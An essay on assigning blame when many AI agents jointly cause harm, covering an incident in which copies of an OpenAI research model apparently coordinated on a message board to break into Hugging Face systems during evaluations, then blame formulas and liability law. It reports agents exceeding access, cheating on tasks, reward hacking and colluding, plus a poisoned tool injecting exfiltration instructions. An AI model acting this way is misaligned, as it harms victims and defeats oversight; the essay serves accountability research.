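METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model have the same learned tendencies, so when one misbehaves in a certain situation, others in that situation are likely to do the same. Anderson describes such failures as correlated. Calling the attackers 700 culprits is therefore misleading, because it suggests 700 independent decisions.

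Counting every copy of a model separately also distorts the scores. Suppose 100 copies each post a stolen credential, and any one credential would have been enough for a break-in. Each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0, and its Shapley value and degree of responsibility are both 1/100. If the investigator treats the model as one agent, all three scores are 1. A developer could therefore make each copy look almost blameless by running more copies.

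The copies differed largely in the tasks OpenAI had given them. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. A copy with an easy task may have had the same tendencies as the attackers but no reason to act on them, so clearing that copy is weak evidence about the model.

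Holding a copy responsible after its run has ended also doesn't help much. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer copy with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer copy took over its projects and expanded them. Blaming only the first copy would overlook that the second continued its work.

There are better reasons to blame the model. Based on the rough figures, about 60% of the research model's copies on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the groups may have differed in their tasks and budgets, but it fits OpenAI's conclusion that the research model was the main driver. OpenAI's containment also targeted the research model. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model and of the models derived from it.

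It isn't always obvious, though, whether two models should count as the same one. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but its later training was different. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later said Astra was not involved. If the whole family were blamed, Astra would be implicated without having done anything.

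A model's conduct also depends on how its developer uses it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, so the result may not apply to the research model.

Anderson raises the possibility of treating the whole swarm as a single agent, which may have behaved worse than its members would have alone. The remark about "peers doing it" suggests it did. But agents mostly found the message board while already looking for ways to cheat, so Anderson is unsure how much the others influenced them. Nobody has run a test like Colosseum's for collusion, comparing the agents' behaviour with and without the board.

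Training may also explain the behaviour. OpenAI's review of one of the training runs behind the research model found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such conduct, for example by giving an agent full credit for copying a hidden reference answer. This is a plausible cause, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own records, and the company hasn't reported retraining the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears. The question was outside METR's remit, but The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

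One way to compare these candidates is to ask what would have happened without each. Removing one copy would probably have changed little. Without the research model, the attack would probably have been smaller, although copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might still have attempted it. If OpenAI had not resumed the evaluations on 7 July, the runs that carried out the attack would not have existed. Only the last claim doesn't require guessing how a model would have behaved, so the case for naming OpenAI as a cause is the strongest. Whether OpenAI also breached a duty is a question of liability. The individual copies still matter because only their transcripts show what the decision to resume the evaluations led to.

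### Two other incidents

OpenAI's agents had also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this roughly two months later, in August, and reported it in September. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its own agents seven days after the attack ended, helped by a victim that had already noticed and disclosed the break-in. A longer delay gives records more time to disappear, and the Hugging Face records had been exposed to tampering within a week.

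Attribution was simpler for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs and could sort them by model because it had set up the runs itself and knew which model was in each one. It didn't have to work back from a victim's logs to an unknown agent. Fewer than 19 runs may have been affected, since one run can contain several unsanctioned actions.

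Even there, the account names could have misled an outsider. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across the institute's runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Anyone who traced an action to the account's creator could have blamed the wrong run. If both runs used the same model, the count by model would still be correct.

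For Hugging Face, identifying the principal was much quicker than working out what each agent had done. One exchange of credentials and account names connected the two companies' investigations. The account of what individual agents did took another 37 days and involved three visits to OpenAI, several rounds of edits and redactions, and about $400,000 of language-model use. METR estimates that its transcripts and the message board still lack a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board.

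## Who answers for a harm that no single agent caused?

OpenAI was the principal of every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so it could answer for the harm before anyone knew which agents did what. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents belong to different principals and each agent behaved reasonably. In these cases of diffuse causation, the harm comes from how the agents react to one another.

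Suppose ten funds each run an agent that trades the same share, which starts at a price of 100. To protect its fund, each agent sells a little whenever the price falls, and its sales lower the price by another 0.15 points for every point of the fall. One agent alone does almost no damage, because a one-point fall leads to another of 0.15 points, then one of 0.02, and the price settles. But ten agents together lower the price by another 1.5 points for every point, so each fall is bigger than the last. After five rounds of selling, a one-point fall has grown to a total drop of about 21 points.

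If the harm is a fall of 20 points, no agent is pivotal, because the other nine would still have added 1.35 points of decline for every point of decline. Four agents would have had to hold back to prevent the crash. Each agent therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0, a degree of responsibility of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/10. The scores are correct, but they are the same for all ten agents.

Even a complete log of every order and every agent's reasoning would show ten agents, each correctly following a sensible rule. The danger came from the combined strength of their reactions, which no fund could have calculated from its own log.

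Similar feedback has occurred in real markets. Reid and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices. Automated trading seems to have contributed to the crash. The trading programs were not language models, but Reid and colleagues expect AI agents to bring the same speed and scale to other markets. They suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction, and circuit breakers that pause trading when many agents act in unison. An individual fund cannot impose either measure on the whole market.

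### Causes that are not agents

A rule that paused trading after a five-point fall would have prevented the crash. The lack of such a rule is therefore a but-for cause, while no single agent's conduct is. An investigator who considers only the agents would miss this cause.

Conditions may also have changed since testing. Six of these trading agents are safe together because they add only 0.9 points for every point, but seven are not. Blaming the seventh agent to arrive would be arbitrary, since it follows the same rule as the others. Reid and colleagues give a similar example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, then faces dozens six months later.

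A compromised supplier is a more serious threat to innocent agents. In another scenario from Reid and colleagues, many organisations' agents use tools hosted on a shared server. An attacker makes a routine-looking update to one tool. The tool still returns the expected data, but its output now includes hidden instructions, such as to forward a copy of the agent's context to a certain address. Some agents obey, while others pass the instructions on in their summaries. Within hours, the instructions reach agents at dozens of organisations with no business relationship to one another.

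The logs would correctly show that these agents sent out confidential data. If an investigator replayed one of them with the recorded tool output, it would probably send the data out again and so seem guilty. The investigator also needs to replay the agent with output from a clean copy of the tool. Similar misconduct at unconnected organisations suggests that the cause may be external, although copies of one model can also fail in the same way without any attack.

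Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count poisoned model updates and phishing attacks on developers among the threats an investigation has to consider. A method that must choose from a list of agents can't identify either cause. Allowing the answer "none" may not be enough, because the language-model judges in Audita's tests never chose it when it was correct.

When someone attacks a supplier, other parties may still be responsible for some of the harm. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat tool output as untrusted, and that publishers sign their releases so users can check where they came from. A principal that ignored an agreed rule of this kind may share the blame, even if its agent was deceived.

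### Blaming the group before its members

One way to assign blame for such a harm is to decide how much the group is to blame, then divide that blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, explain why starting with individuals can fail. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each believes that holding back would achieve nothing. Judged by those beliefs, each has almost no blame, even though together they caused the fish to die out.

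Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating. In simplified notation, its blame is

blame = (p₁ − p₂) × (N − c)/N

Here p₁ is the probability of the harm as things stood, p₂ is the probability if the group had coordinated, and c is the extra cost of coordinating. N determines how much that cost excuses the group. If the group could have coordinated in several ways, its blame is the highest value that any of them gives.

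Suppose the ten funds faced a 90% chance of a crash and could have reduced it to 10% by agreeing on limits. If c is 20 and N is 100, the group's blame is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If c is 90, because the funds had no practical way to agree, the group's blame is only 0.08. Friedenberg and Halpern divide this blame using the Shapley value, so ten identical funds would get 0.064 each when c is 20.

The result depends heavily on whose beliefs and costs the formula uses. In another of their examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote against it. Members could have pressured one another, at a cost. The table shows the blame calculated from four members' points of view.

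| Member | Blame of the whole group | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no; switching would have cost her 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Voted no; switching would have cost her 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Voted no; switching would have cost her 2,000, and she thought the others less likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group's blame for the same vote thus ranges from 0.157 to 0.560. Even the member who voted yes gets some blame, because she could have pressured the others. An agent that did its own job properly could likewise be blamed for not influencing its neighbours.

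To use this method, someone has to estimate what every possible subgroup could have achieved and at what cost. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that society could decide which beliefs and costs are reasonable, but people could then dispute those decisions instead. It may also have been wrong for the agents to coordinate. If competing sellers could have prevented a harm only by agreeing on prices, they could be blamed under this method for failing to collude.

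Some philosophers deny that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. If Cooper is right, an investigator could find the ten funds collectively responsible without being able to assign a share to any of them.

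### Who could have made sure that someone was responsible?

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) take a different approach that needs no probabilities or costs. They hold an agent responsible for a harm only if it had an action that would have guaranteed avoiding the harm, whatever later agents did. If no agent had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. They call an agent second-order responsible if it could have guaranteed that no gap would arise.

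Suppose reviewers R1, R2 and R3 vote in turn, each sees the earlier votes, and all three approve a fraudulent payment that needs two approvals. R3 couldn't have stopped the payment, which already had two approvals. R2 could have refused, but R3 might then have supplied the second approval. R1 couldn't have guaranteed that the payment would be blocked either, so there is a responsibility gap.

If only one of R1 and R2 had refused, however, R3 could have stopped the payment and would have been responsible for approving it. R1 and R2 are therefore each second-order responsible for leaving nobody answerable. R3 escapes responsibility because it voted last, even if it was just as careless as the others.

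If there is still a gap at the second order, one can ask who could have prevented that gap, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that with n agents, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower, as long as the harm was avoidable. The proof requires each agent to act once, in a fixed order, knowing the earlier actions. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) covers agents that act repeatedly, but its guarantee is much weaker. For ten agents that each make one yes-or-no decision, its limit is order 1,023, while Jiang and Naumov's is order 10, which would already be difficult to explain to a court.

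Responsibility depends heavily on the sequence of decisions. If the reviewers voted simultaneously, none of them could guarantee anything, and nobody would be responsible at any order. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study a similar case with three polluting factories and conclude that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst choice for individual responsibility. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules solve this problem by establishing who must give way. The trading agents have no such sequence, because they act repeatedly and often at the same time.

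This approach is probably more useful for designing a system than for judging its agents afterwards. According to *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, a first-order gap is often a sign that managers assigned tasks without making anyone accountable, and a second-order gap is often a sign that the leadership never properly defined the managers' roles. The company that set up the review panel could have avoided the gap by giving the last reviewer a veto. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend making particular roles accountable in advance, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its use.

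### When nobody has agreed on the duties

Both approaches assume that people agree on what the agents should have prevented. Suppose 1,000 agents with different principals each send a free public data service one request a minute, and the service collapses. Its owner, the agents' principals and its other users all accept the same log and causal analysis, but they disagree about who is to blame. The owner says the agents were outsiders who abused the service, the principals say it was open to everyone and had no stated limit, and the other users say the owner should have set one.

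Participants in a shared marketplace can agree beforehand on who answers for a harm. Reid and colleagues describe agreements that cover the agents' obligations, dispute resolution and liability. On the open internet, a voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it, so an investigator who applies its rules to other agents is holding them to terms they never accepted.

Common practice can't fill this gap. In simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. Judged by what such agents normally do, none of them did anything wrong. Reid and colleagues also note that an organisation whose agents hold back will lose out to those whose agents don't, so restraint is unlikely to become normal without enforcement.

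An investigator can still report the causal facts and give a separate verdict under each plausible set of duties. For the data service, that would at least show what the parties disagree about. But a court, or someone else with the authority to choose a standard, would have to decide who pays.

### Can the law reach the principals?

Srinivasan (2026), in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current liability rules assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A fund could still argue that the crash would have happened without its agent.

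Srinivasan considers a coordinating agent that hands work to another company's agent, which calls a third company's. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts, but here an agent chose them while it was running. The doctrine that makes an employer answer for its employees requires a principal that authorised the action, but there may be no company that chose this combination of agents. Srinivasan therefore recommends mandatory logs at every handoff and verifiable identities that link each agent to its developer. These measures would help with a chain of delegation, but in the trading example the logs are already complete and everyone knows who the developers are.

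#### Joint liability

Where several parties are jointly and severally liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then try to recover part of it from the others. If the crash cost a victim $10 million and only one of the ten funds could pay, that fund would owe $10 million, although its Shapley share is $1 million. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley values fit some earlier court decisions on dividing damages. Shapley values could therefore help the funds divide the cost among themselves.

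Joint liability protects the victim when a culprit is bankrupt or missing. But it only determines how much each liable party may have to pay, not whether anyone is liable. If liability requires carelessness and all ten funds were careful, none of them is liable.

#### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies it to defective software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they consider how other connected products can be expected to affect it. An agent that is safe on its own might therefore count as defective if it becomes dangerous when it interacts with other agents.

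The victim normally still has to prove the defect and its link to the damage. The Directive also covers only certain losses to individuals, such as injury, damage to property that isn't used only for business, and loss of private data. The funds couldn't use it to recover their losses from the crash, and a company couldn't use it to recover a fraudulent payment.

#### Duties on deployers

The law can also require companies to take precautions and hold them liable if they don't. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically (Article 12). Providers and deployers of these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

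These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Agents that trade shares or approve invoices probably fall outside the high-risk category. Even where the duties apply, each company keeps only its own logs, and the Act doesn't require companies to make their logs compatible.

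#### Presumptions against a party without records

A court can also presume facts against a party that fails to produce evidence. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, it must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so a company that never kept a record might be better off than one that kept it and refuses to hand it over.

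A broader presumption could remove that advantage. Suppose R1 and R2 approved the fraudulent payment, but R3's principal kept no record of R3's vote. As before, the Blackstone rule leaves a third of the blame unassigned. If a court presumed that R3 approved, R3 would receive that third, so its principal would gain nothing from not keeping records.

An attacker could also use the presumption to frame R3 by deleting the record of its honest refusal. R3's principal should therefore be able to rebut the presumption, for example with a signed copy of the vote held by another party. Srinivasan suggests another rebuttable presumption, that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. That would give the victim someone to sue in a chain of delegation, but a market of independent traders has no coordinating agent.

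### Liability without identifying the agent

When all the suspected agents have the same principal, there is a strong case for holding that principal liable without finding out which agent acted. The principal decided how many agents to run and what they could access, and it controls most of the evidence. If victims had to identify the agent, a company could avoid liability by running thousands of short-lived copies and keeping poor logs. Identifying the agent still matters for fixing the fault, but the victim can be compensated first.

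When the agents have different principals, making all of them pay is harder to justify. It compensates the victim and gives the principals a reason to develop shared safeguards, but it charges a principal whose agent tried to prevent the harm as much as one whose agent helped cause it. On networks where most agents have no known principal, only principals who had identified themselves would pay, which would give everyone a reason to stay anonymous.

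Shared liability may also do little to prevent the harm. If the crash costs $100 million and the ten funds split the cost equally, each pays $10 million. If only one fund stops trading this way, the crash still happens and that fund still pays. The cost might persuade some funds to stop, but four would have to do so to prevent the crash. If the exchange had to pay instead, it would have a strong reason to spend $1 million on a rule that paused trading, because that rule would work whatever the funds did.

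It makes sense to look first for a party that had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so alone. In many markets this will be the operator. On the open internet there may be no such party, but an insurance pool could compensate victims without a finding that any contributor was to blame. The pool would need a way to collect from agents whose principals are unknown, because otherwise the identifiable principals would pay for everyone.
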